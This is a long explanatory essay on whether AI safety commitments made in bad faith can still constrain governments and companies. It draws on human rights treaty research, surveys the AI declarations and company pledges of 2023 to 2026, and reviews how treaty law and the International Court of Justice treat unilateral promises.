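# Can AI safety commitments made in bad faith still constrain the signatories later?

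## What a bad-faith commitment is, and why governments make one

Guatemala ratified the United Nations convention on discrimination against women in 1982. General Efraín Ríos Montt had seized power in a coup that year, dissolved Congress and suspended the political parties, according to the advocacy group World Without Genocide, and the state was killing and imprisoning people for their politics. By 1992 Guatemala had ratified all six core UN human rights treaties, but its conduct had not improved. Violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995, according to Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*.

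A bad-faith (or insincere) commitment is a public promise made with no intention of keeping it. Some of the governments now signing international statements on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may be doing so in bad faith. These agreements are too recent to show whether campaigners, courts or rival governments can later use such promises against the governments that made them. The best evidence comes from human rights treaties, which have a record of half a century.

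By signing a treaty, a government states its support for the text. Ratification, a later formal act that often follows a vote in the legislature, makes the treaty binding on the state. Signing alone obliges a government only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (Simmons 2009, *Mobilizing for Human Rights*). A political declaration, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. Treaties sometimes follow declarations. Comstock (2021), in *Committed to Rights*, gives the example of the 1959 Declaration on the Rights of the Child, which prepared the ground for a binding convention thirty years later.

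Decoupling is sociologists' term for a lasting gap between a government's formal policy and its actions, as in Guatemala after 1982. Compliance pull is the pressure to obey that a rule exerts through its clarity and legitimacy, apart from any threat of punishment. A lever is a way for someone other than the signer to use a commitment to make breaking it harder. Guatemala created a potential lever when its report to the United Nations on the civil and political rights covenant stated that anyone domiciled in the country could invoke the covenant against any civil or military authority. A signer backslides when it weakens, reinterprets or leaves a commitment to get free of it.

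### Four signers who look the same from outside

Suppose four governments ratify the convention against torture. The first intends to comply and can. The second intends to comply but cannot, because it lacks the money to retrain its police or has no real control of its army. The third has no intention of changing anything. The fourth is sincere, but five years later it loses office to a government that brings torture back. At ratification, the four commitments look identical to an observer. Ten years after ratification, the observer sees torture in three of the countries, but only one of those three ratified in bad faith.

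Whether Guatemala made its commitments in bad faith is hard to judge. In 1982 a general ruled without a legislature. By February 1992 the country had a Congress again, and that Congress approved the covenant on civil and political rights. Some of the people behind the later ratifications may have been sincere but unable to control the army.

Much of the statistical work does not separate governments that cannot comply from those that never meant to. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer (2008), in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, for example, group together governments that ratify "without the capacity or willingness to comply". A count of broken promises is therefore not a count of bad-faith ones, because it includes governments that tried and failed and misses any that signed in bad faith but later had to comply.

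Simmons, a political scientist, sorts governments differently, because she also wants to explain why some don't ratify. Her sincere ratifiers value a treaty's content and expect to comply. Her "false negatives" share the treaty's values but don't ratify, usually because something at home makes ratification difficult. The United States, for example, held back from the civil and political rights covenant for decades, although it strongly resembles the US Bill of Rights. Her strategic ratifiers join for a near-term advantage, such as escaping criticism, and gamble that nobody will hold them to the text. She calls a government that ratifies with no real attachment to the contents a "false positive". Burundi, Uzbekistan and Cambodia had all ratified the six core human rights treaties when she wrote, but none had a record to match.

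Simmons thinks most ratifiers are sincere. If ratifying had no drawbacks, she argues, every government would have done it at once, whereas the civil and political rights covenant took ten years to get the 35 ratifications it needed to enter into force. But Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that many of the worst abusers had ratified too. Of the states that Amnesty International and the US State Department had identified as extreme abusers in 2002, 68 percent had ratified the torture convention, 86 percent the civil and political rights covenant, and all of them the convention against racial discrimination. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Simmons measures how quickly governments join, and democracies joined the early treaties sooner, but by 2002 most other governments had joined as well.

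The best evidence that a government never meant to keep a commitment would be internal records from before the signature, such as cabinet minutes or legal advice, but governments rarely open these while the question still matters. Conduct at the time of signing is easier to observe. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012), in *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?*, found that autocrats who later joined the Genocide Convention, the civil and political rights covenant or the torture convention had tortured more beforehand than those who did not join. On a broader index of repression, only the result for the Genocide Convention was statistically firm. Such conduct suggests bad faith but doesn't prove it, because a leader who tortures heavily up to the week of signing could still be about to reform.

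The parts of a treaty that a government declines can also suggest bad faith. The torture convention has two optional articles, one allowing complaints by other governments and one by individuals. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, counts 38 dictatorships that ratified the convention by 1996, only five of which accepted both articles. Reservations, the formal statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty, are harder to interpret. Simmons treats them as possible evidence of resistance. Yet Switzerland entered three reservations to the civil and political rights covenant out of deference to the law of its cantons, and a government that signs cynically and expects no enforcement has little reason to draft any.

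Later admissions are another source of evidence. Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile ratified the torture convention in 1988, and a decade later the former dictator was in British custody because of it. "It never occurred to us", his human rights adviser said afterwards, that anyone would use the convention to detain him. Even this admission is more about how the government expected the convention to be enforced than about whether it intended to comply.

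### Why a violator signs

Hathaway's *The Cost of Commitment* (2003) starts from a seemingly perverse pattern in who ratified the torture convention. Afghanistan and Colombia ratified it in 1987, while Belgium and Iceland, with far better records, waited until the second half of the 1990s. About 40 percent of the countries with the most recorded torture had ratified, roughly the same share as among countries with none on record. Hathaway argues that when a treaty has little enforcement, the burden a government expects from joining depends on both how much it would have to change and how likely anyone is to make it change.

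Suppose a dictator would lose 100 units of whatever he values by ending torture, and he sees a 1% chance that a court or a crowd will force him to do it. His expected loss from joining a treaty against torture is 1. A law-abiding government might need only minor reforms, at a loss of 5, but its independent judges would certainly insist on them, so its expected loss is 5, higher than the dictator's. Simmons found that countries with English-style common law, where judges tend to have more power over governments, ratified five of the six core treaties markedly more slowly, which fits this logic.

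The ease of joining doesn't explain why a government joins, since staying out is also easy. The most familiar motive is legitimacy. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that repressive governments face the most outside scrutiny, and that ratification gives them a ready reply. They add that, among repressive governments, those least constrained at home ratify most, because they need not worry about domestic groups holding them to the text. Ríos Montt, with no Congress and no active parties, fits that description well.

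But the manoeuvre is easy to see through. A 2010 post on The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, reports the objection that it would make little sense for Western states to reward such obvious insincerity. In *Rewards for Ratification* (2014), Nielsen and Simmons tested whether states that ratified the civil and political rights covenant, the torture convention or their optional complaint procedures received more foreign aid, new trade agreements and investment treaties, or more public praise. They found almost no evidence of such rewards, even after trying different time lags and allowing for aid that arrived shortly before ratification as an inducement.

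Nobody can observe what leaders privately hope for. But they argue that if the hope of reward regularly led governments to ratify, ratifying would bring rewards on average, or governments would learn to stop expecting them. Donors seem to give little weight to the signature. When the US Congress barred economic aid to severe violators in 1975, it commissioned reports on each recipient's conduct instead of relying on treaty membership.

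The result rules out the possibility that outsiders regularly reward ratification with money or praise. It does not rule out leaders who ratified because they wrongly expected a reward, or who wanted to avoid blame, since the benefit of avoiding blame would be criticism that never came. Simmons calls this second motive "social camouflage". Campaigners have limited staff, so a government that is one of 50 holdouts makes a smaller target than one of five. Consistent with that, governments ratified three of the six core treaties somewhat sooner as more of their neighbours did. If outsiders gave no reward for the signature, they have none to withdraw when the signer breaks its word.

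There is better evidence that governments sign for gains at home. Vreeland followed 119 dictatorships from 1985 to 1996, of which 46 signed the torture convention. Multiparty dictatorships made up 43 percent of the observations but 29 of the 46 signers. After he controlled for other factors, they were still more than twice as likely as other dictatorships to sign in any given year. Vreeland argues that when a dictator legalises parties, the limits on dissent become unclear, some opponents overstep them, and the police torture more people than they would if fear kept everyone quiet. The parties are also strong enough to ask for concessions, and signing the convention is an easy one to make. Torture and signing therefore rise together without either causing the other. Once Vreeland took account of parties and his other controls, the level of torture no longer clearly predicted signing. Chile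 legalised parties in 1987 and signed that year. A one-party state that rules by fear has a reason to refuse, since even a symbolic gesture against torture weakens the threat.

This fits poorly with the claim that unconstrained governments ratify most. Vreeland studied one treaty and Hafner-Burton and colleagues seven, with different measures of constraint, and the answer may well vary from treaty to treaty. The answer matters in practice because if legal parties pressured the government into signing, somebody in the country already wants to use the commitment, whereas a promise made by an unconstrained ruler alone may have no one at home to take it up.

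Hollyer and Rosendorff interpret the same signatures as a threat. The torture convention is dangerous mainly to a leader who loses power, because other member states can then arrest, prosecute or extradite him. A dictator who signs and goes on torturing is in effect telling his opponents that he does not expect to fall and will do what it takes to stay. A weaker dictator could not take that risk. In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011), they report that regimes that signed faced less domestic opposition and survived longer than those that did not. Secure rulers would probably have lasted longer anyway, so this comparison cannot establish that the convention kept anyone in office. This is the selection effect, the error of crediting a treaty with differences that already existed between states that joined and states that did not. On his blog, Vreelander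 (2010), Vreeland contrasted these dictators with the leaders of new democracies, who join human rights treaties because they are unsure of keeping power and want to constrain whoever might overthrow them.

Simmons offers a simpler explanation. Ratifying brings benefits at once and any costs come later, so a ruler who cares mainly about the near future will ratify. Autocrats should therefore tend to ratify late in their time in office and leave the consequences to the next government. She found this pattern for four of the six core treaties among countries that had never been democratic, and for none among democracies. Extra years in power made no difference for the torture convention, and the pattern was reversed for the convention against racial discrimination. Short-term thinking probably explains some insincere ratifications, but not those of the torture convention, the treaty that most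 of the research has focused on.

Signers differ in their motives and in the risks they see. Hollyer and Rosendorff's dictator knows that the convention could hurt him, which is why signing it impresses others, but he is betting that he will never be in a position where it can. The others think the text is almost harmless. All of them have judged, with considerable inside knowledge, that the promise will not hurt them. If a signer expects no harm, how could harm arise later, and who would impose it?

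## What governments and companies have promised on AI safety

People can hold a signer to a promise only if it requires something specific and someone else can find out whether the signer did it. Most AI safety commitments that governments and companies have made since 2023 fail at least one of these conditions. No agreement between governments on AI safety is legally binding yet, although one treaty will become so if enough signers ratify it.

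| The promise | Who made it | Does it bind? | Who could detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023: cooperate on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | Nobody, because it requires no particular act |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024: work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU; China did not sign | No | Anyone, since the thresholds either appear or don't |
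| Council of Europe AI convention, open for signature since September 2024: keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified | Not yet in force | Other parties, through reports, once it is in force |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024: humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | US and China | No | Only insiders or intelligence services |
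| Paris statement, February 2025: inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 signatories, including China; the US and UK declined | No | Nobody, for lack of specific duties |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026: voluntary cooperation on access to AI and on trustworthy systems | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No | Nobody, for lack of specific duties |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026: a forum for discussion | All 193 member states had a seat | No | Not applicable, since members pledged no conduct |
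| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | No | Each government, if the other stays silent about an incident it learns of |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026: humans take part in military decisions that use AI | US and China, by the US account | No | Only insiders or intelligence services |
| White House pledges, July 2023 onwards: eight commitments on safety, security and public trust | 16 companies | No | Outside researchers, but only from what companies publish |
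| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024: publish a safety framework and follow it | 16 companies at first, later more | No | Anyone, for the publishing; mostly company staff, for the rest |

### Declarations at summits

The British government convened the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments attending agreed that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to work together to identify the risks and develop policies to deal with them. A government that took no further action would not have broken any specific term of the declaration.

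The ministers who met in Seoul six months later made a more specific commitment. They agreed to work on thresholds beyond which an AI model would pose severe risks, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The closing statement from that summit, in February 2025, contained no thresholds. Campaigners can point to the missed target, but the ministers had promised only to work on thresholds.

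The Paris statement dealt mostly with inclusion, access and sustainability. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his summit speech. If signing such statements had no downside, governments would presumably sign all of them, as Simmons argued about treaties, so signing even a political declaration probably has a small downside. But refusing can also win support at home from people who dislike regulation, and that may have mattered more to the US government than avoiding a burden.

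A year later, the US joined more than 80 countries in signing the New Delhi Declaration at a summit hosted by India. The signers endorsed voluntary initiatives to widen access to AI and to share tools for making it trustworthy, so governments wary of obligations had little reason to object.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is broader still, but it isn't really a commitment. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. The US took part at working level. Six months of consultations had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. In these, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The General Assembly has so far mandated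 only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

Tanner and colleagues also report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and which would probably be based in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is cooperation on innovation, so signatories make few safety commitments that others could later quote.

### The Council of Europe convention

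The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty in the table, and the only item that could eventually give courts and other governments a legal text to rely on. Parties must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention's principles include transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must have a usable remedy, including enough information to contest a decision. Each party also needs a process for assessing and reducing risks, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

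A party has more freedom with private companies. It can apply the convention's principles to them directly, or address the risks they create by "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records the choices so far. Norway undertook when it signed to apply the principles to private companies, while Ukraine chose the second, looser option. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act, although in the same summer, as Tanner and colleagues note, it postponed that law's duties on high-risk systems by 16 months.

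The exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house might therefore not breach the convention. An intelligence agency that used AI for surveillance would fall under older human rights law rather than the convention.

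Once the convention is in force, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. It must also have domestic bodies that oversee compliance. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty has no jurisdiction clause, which would let one party take another to an international court.

The convention was not yet in force in October 2026, although several websites state that it has been since 2025. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed no other ratification and no date of entry into force. Even if four more states had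 ratified by the end of that month, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

Signatures have come in faster. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Fifteen of the signatories are member states of the Council, and the others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China has not signed. The United States signed under President Biden on the day the convention opened for signature, and the Trump administration has neither ratified the convention nor withdrawn the signature.

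### Washington and Beijing

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment is specific, but it probably required no change from the United States, which already had a policy of keeping a human in the loop. Checking compliance would require access to nuclear command systems, which neither government gives outsiders.

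Broader talks on AI had begun badly. In Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the talks planned for that September would be the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

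During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They issued separate texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The texts nearly match, except that the White House version uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and sets the next exchange "by November 2026" where the Chinese version has "in November 2026".

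Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A government that kept quiet about a dangerous event could therefore argue that the event had not qualified. The Associated Press noted in *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit was one page long and gave few details.

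The latest promise is the least certain. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what they had agreed on military AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the others might not.

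China's account is different. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The article doesn't mention any agreement on this or any military use of AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the meeting. If the US accused China of breaking this promise, Beijing could reply that it had never made it in that form.

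Even an agreed text would leave open what counts as human involvement. Governments have argued about that for more than a decade in talks on autonomous weapons under a UN treaty on conventional arms. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that these governments agree that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They disagree on whether the law already requires human control. Austria and Pakistan argued in 2025 that the laws of war imply it. The US replied that control and judgment are useful guidance for obeying those laws but are not legally required. A firm promise that a human will always be involved would go further than the US position, at least as a matter of policy. But if "involved" means only that an officer launches a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets, the promise would constrain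 very little.

### What companies promised

Companies made the first pledges in this period. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to test their models by having people try to provoke dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

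The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, so, read literally, it required nothing of a company that stayed behind the leaders. In September the White House changed the benchmark to each company's own most advanced model. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the pledges remained in place.

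In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched for evidence published by each company by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

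The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company had reported on its models' capabilities, which buyers want to know about anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared private information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests AI models.

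Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with eleven scoring zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 percent, while its results section gives 22.9 percent. Only the first figure can be right, because no company met all three of the commitment's indicators, and with eleven zeros the average cannot exceed 20.8 percent.

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence of compliance. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights. Some of the sixteen companies largely don't develop models. Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, although only eight made models that produced either. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations,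 even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also can't show whether signing changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the pledges better, which would be another selection effect, this time among companies.

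The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are more specific. Each signer promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit explaining how it would test its models for severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Sixteen companies signed, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, and more joined later. Anyone could check whether signers met the publication deadline, and several missed it. The second promise is much harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold and runs most of the tests.

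Newer arrangements may let governments see more of companies' models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency, has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (since 2024) and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (announced in May 2026) to evaluate their models before release. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rules out mandatory licences, so a company that stopped cooperating would break no law.

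### Signs of insincerity

Most of the evidence of insincerity concerns companies. Missing the Seoul deadline is a stronger sign than scoring zero on weight security, because publishing a framework is easy and reveals no secrets. But a company that missed it may have meant to publish and then run short of staff or changed its plans. Inflection, one of the first White House signers, lost its chief executive and most of its employees to Microsoft in March 2024, so its score of 37 percent may reflect how little it could still do.

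The understanding on military AI raises a different doubt, which is whether the Trump administration wants to be bound by it. In June 2026, five months before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Tanner and colleagues, it ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. An administration that objects to such limits may not want to be restricted by a promise to China either. But it could want control over its suppliers and still want a human to approve every strike, and the doubt remains a guess until the revised directive can be compared with a written version of the understanding. There is even less evidence on the Chinese side, since Beijing has not publicly confirmed the promise that Bessent described.

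The Council of Europe convention shows few signs of bad faith. A state that takes the looser option on private companies is open about what it is not promising. Two years after the convention opened, 20 of the 21 signatories had not ratified it. This may only mean that parliaments are slow, but it is also what one would expect if governments took the duties seriously enough to hesitate. A wave of ratifications by the worst violators, like the one that followed the human rights treaties, would look more suspicious. The US case resembles that of a sincere signer whose successor has other plans, and it is not reliable evidence of what the officials who signed in 2024 intended.

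Insincerity about the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts is almost impossible to detect, because a sincere government and an insincere one can behave identically without breaching them. It is also too early to judge the US-China incident channel. Its first test was the November round of the dialogue, which neither Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's published remarks about that meeting mentioned. The harder test will come when either government has an AI incident it would rather keep secret.

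## How international law treats a promise the signer never meant to keep

Under international law, a state consents to a treaty by a formal outward act, such as ratification, and its duties follow from that act whatever its leaders privately intended. A government that ratified an AI treaty while planning to break it would still be bound by it, even if cabinet minutes later revealed the plan.

### Treaties

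The basic rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. Most of the rules also apply to states that haven't joined, because they are custom, meaning practice that states follow because they consider it law. LegaCarta's database entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes the whole convention as a codification of binding custom, although lawyers still argue about some articles.

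Under Article 11, a state can consent to a treaty by signing it, exchanging documents, ratifying it or using any other method the parties have agreed on. Ratification normally takes effect between states when the government deposits a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. Nobody inquires into motives at that point. A state that ratifies insincerely intends to become a party but not to meet its obligations, and its lack of intent to comply doesn't affect whether its consent is valid.

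A state also cannot argue later that its insincerity made its consent defective. Under Article 42, it can challenge its consent only on narrow grounds set out in the convention. These cover officials who exceeded their authority, mistakes about essential facts, fraud, bribery, coercion, and treaties that conflict with fundamental norms such as the ban on genocide. A private plan to break the treaty is not among them. If it were, any violator could escape by confessing to bad faith, and dishonest signers would be less bound than honest ones.

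Under Article 49 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that was tricked into a treaty by another negotiator's fraud can cancel it, but the deceiver cannot use its own lie to get out. The deceived state can cancel the whole treaty, or in some cases only the affected clauses, though it loses this right if it learns the truth and carries on as before. Cancelling is of little use to anyone who wants the deceiver to comply. If China discovered that the United States had lied about its data centres to win an agreement capping the computing power used to train AI, China could cancel the agreement, but then neither country would have a cap. The convention also doesn't define fraud, and hiding a plan without telling a specific lie probably wouldn't count.

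Article 27 also bars a state from using its own law to excuse a violation. Article 46 makes an exception where the state's consent broke a domestic rule about who may conclude treaties, but the rule must be of fundamental importance and the breach obvious to other states. Governments don't always invoke such defects. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. Colombia later annulled the note under its own law because the minister had lacked the authority to make such a commitment. Yet it has not challenged the commitment internationally, according to the International Law Commission (2006), the UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law.

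Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 requires the parties to perform it in good faith. This duty concerns conduct, so a government that signed cynically but then complied has not breached it. The parties must also interpret the treaty in good faith. Its words have their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and a signer cannot rely on a private reading that the other parties did not share.

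Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose until it has made clear that it will not become a party, so a silent decision never to ratify doesn't end the duty. The US signature on the Council of Europe's AI convention still stands, so the duty probably still applies to the United States as customary international law, but it requires little. A state that signs a treaty to hand over a warship and then sinks the ship has defeated the treaty's purpose. It is hard to think of a comparable act for the AI convention, because a government that used AI unfairly today could still start complying on the day it ratified.

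Under Article 70, withdrawal ends a state's duty to perform a treaty but does not affect obligations and legal situations that arose while it was a party. A government that broke the treaty in March and whose withdrawal took effect in December is still responsible for the violation. However, other states may be unable to take it to court. The International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the AI convention has no jurisdiction clause.

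### Promises outside treaties

Most AI commitments are not treaties, but they may still be binding. In 1973 New Zealand and Australia sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear in court and went on testing. Between June and October 1974, French officials made several statements about stopping. The president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground tests after that summer's series. A diplomatic note told New Zealand that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events", which New Zealand regarded as an escape clause. In July the president told a press conference that the round would be the last. In October the defence minister twice told reporters that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and when someone remarked that he had left out the phrase about the normal course of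 events, he agreed.

The International Court of Justice (1974) held that these statements, taken together, legally bound France to stop. It therefore ended New Zealand's case, by nine votes to six, because the case no longer had a purpose. The majority reasoned that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, even if it gets nothing in return and no other state accepts. In the majority's view, France had to assume that others might rely on what its president announced publicly, and it could not have reserved an arbitrary right to change its mind.

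This reading was surprising, because seven weeks earlier New Zealand's prime minister had declared that nothing France had said amounted to an assurance, and France had never accepted that the law required it to stop testing. In *Word Made Law*, his comment on the two cases, the legal scholar Thomas Franck observed that the majority had chosen not to confront whether the tests were illegal. Finding a promise let the judges avoid that question, which gave them a reason to read the French statements generously and makes the case a weaker precedent than it looks.

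France did stop testing in the atmosphere, but it was bound only to what it had promised. When France announced in 1995 that it would resume underground tests, New Zealand went back to the court, which refused to reopen the case because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

The judges took a stricter line in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, which had fought over the frontier in December 1974. While African mediators were working on the dispute, Mali's president told Agence France-Presse that his country could not justify fighting over a scrap of land. He said he would comply even if the mediators decided that the border ran through Bamako, his capital. Burkina Faso later argued that this bound Mali to accept the mediators' report. Mali called the remark "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences".

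A chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) agreed with Mali that the remark created no legal duty, and called for special caution with declarations not addressed to anyone in particular. It explained that France's situation had been different because France could hardly have signed a settlement with New Zealand without undermining its claim that the tests were lawful. Public statements were therefore the only way France could commit itself. Mali and Burkina Faso could have made a formal agreement but had not.

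In both cases the judges inferred the president's intent from his words and the circumstances, without trying to find out what he privately thought. They did not defer to the other side's reading either; if they had, New Zealand's doubts would have settled the French case. The test is whether an impartial observer would conclude that the state meant to take on a legal duty.

The International Law Commission turned these rulings into guiding principles in 2006. A declaration binds a state only if it is clear and specific, and if its scope is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. The reactions of other states matter too. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can always commit their state, while other officials may do so within their own field. Earlier that year, the court considered a speech in which Rwanda's justice minister promised that her government would shortly withdraw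 its remaining reservations to human rights treaties. The judges accepted that a justice minister might bind her state in some circumstances, but found this promise not specific enough to bind Rwanda.

The commission is now studying written agreements that governments don't intend to be legally binding. In June 2026 it considered five draft conclusions, which Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, introduced as chair of its drafting committee. Under the drafts, whether an agreement is binding depends on the participants' shared intention, assessed case by case. A clause stating that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that they didn't intend to be bound, but other parts of the text, such as a clause on settling disputes, may contradict it. An agreement's title isn't decisive either. In *Somalia v. Kenya* the court treated a memorandum of understanding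 as a treaty. Where the text is silent, one has to weigh the other evidence together, including how the participants behaved afterwards. The commission has left the detailed list of indicators for a later session.

Governments can also combine binding and non-binding promises in one text. Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, reports that two codes of conduct on maritime security are expressly non-binding except for one provision each, on mutual assistance in one and on consultations in the other. An AI declaration could do the same by adding a binding duty to report incidents to an otherwise voluntary text. This might have a drawback, though, because the International Law Commission's special rapporteur has argued that a single binding provision turns the whole agreement into a treaty.

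### Two AI promises under these tests

The Bletchley Declaration almost certainly creates no legal duty, because it requires no particular act that a court could enforce. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, class it as soft law, a term for texts meant to guide governments without binding them. The title "declaration" would not by itself stop it from being binding, since a treaty can have any name.

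Several of the commission's members pointed out, however, that a non-binding text can count as evidence of how states understand an existing treaty. If every party to the Council of Europe convention endorsed a summit declaration explaining which AI risks the convention requires them to assess, a court could consider the declaration when interpreting that duty.

The understanding on military AI that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting is a less obvious case. Trump and Xi can both bind their countries, and the Vienna Convention does not rule out that an unwritten agreement has legal force. But neither government has published the words the two leaders used. Bessent is not among the officials who can always commit the United States, and military AI is far from a Treasury secretary's field. China has confirmed none of his three versions, and a court that accepted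 one would probably choose the narrowest.

The reasoning in the Mali case also counts against a legal duty. Nothing prevented the governments from making a formal agreement, since they had published nearly identical texts on AI incidents two months earlier. The French case suggests that if Trump announced publicly, repeatedly and without qualification that no American weapon would strike without a human decision, other governments could argue that he had bound the United States, whatever Xi had promised.

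### Why wording matters without a court

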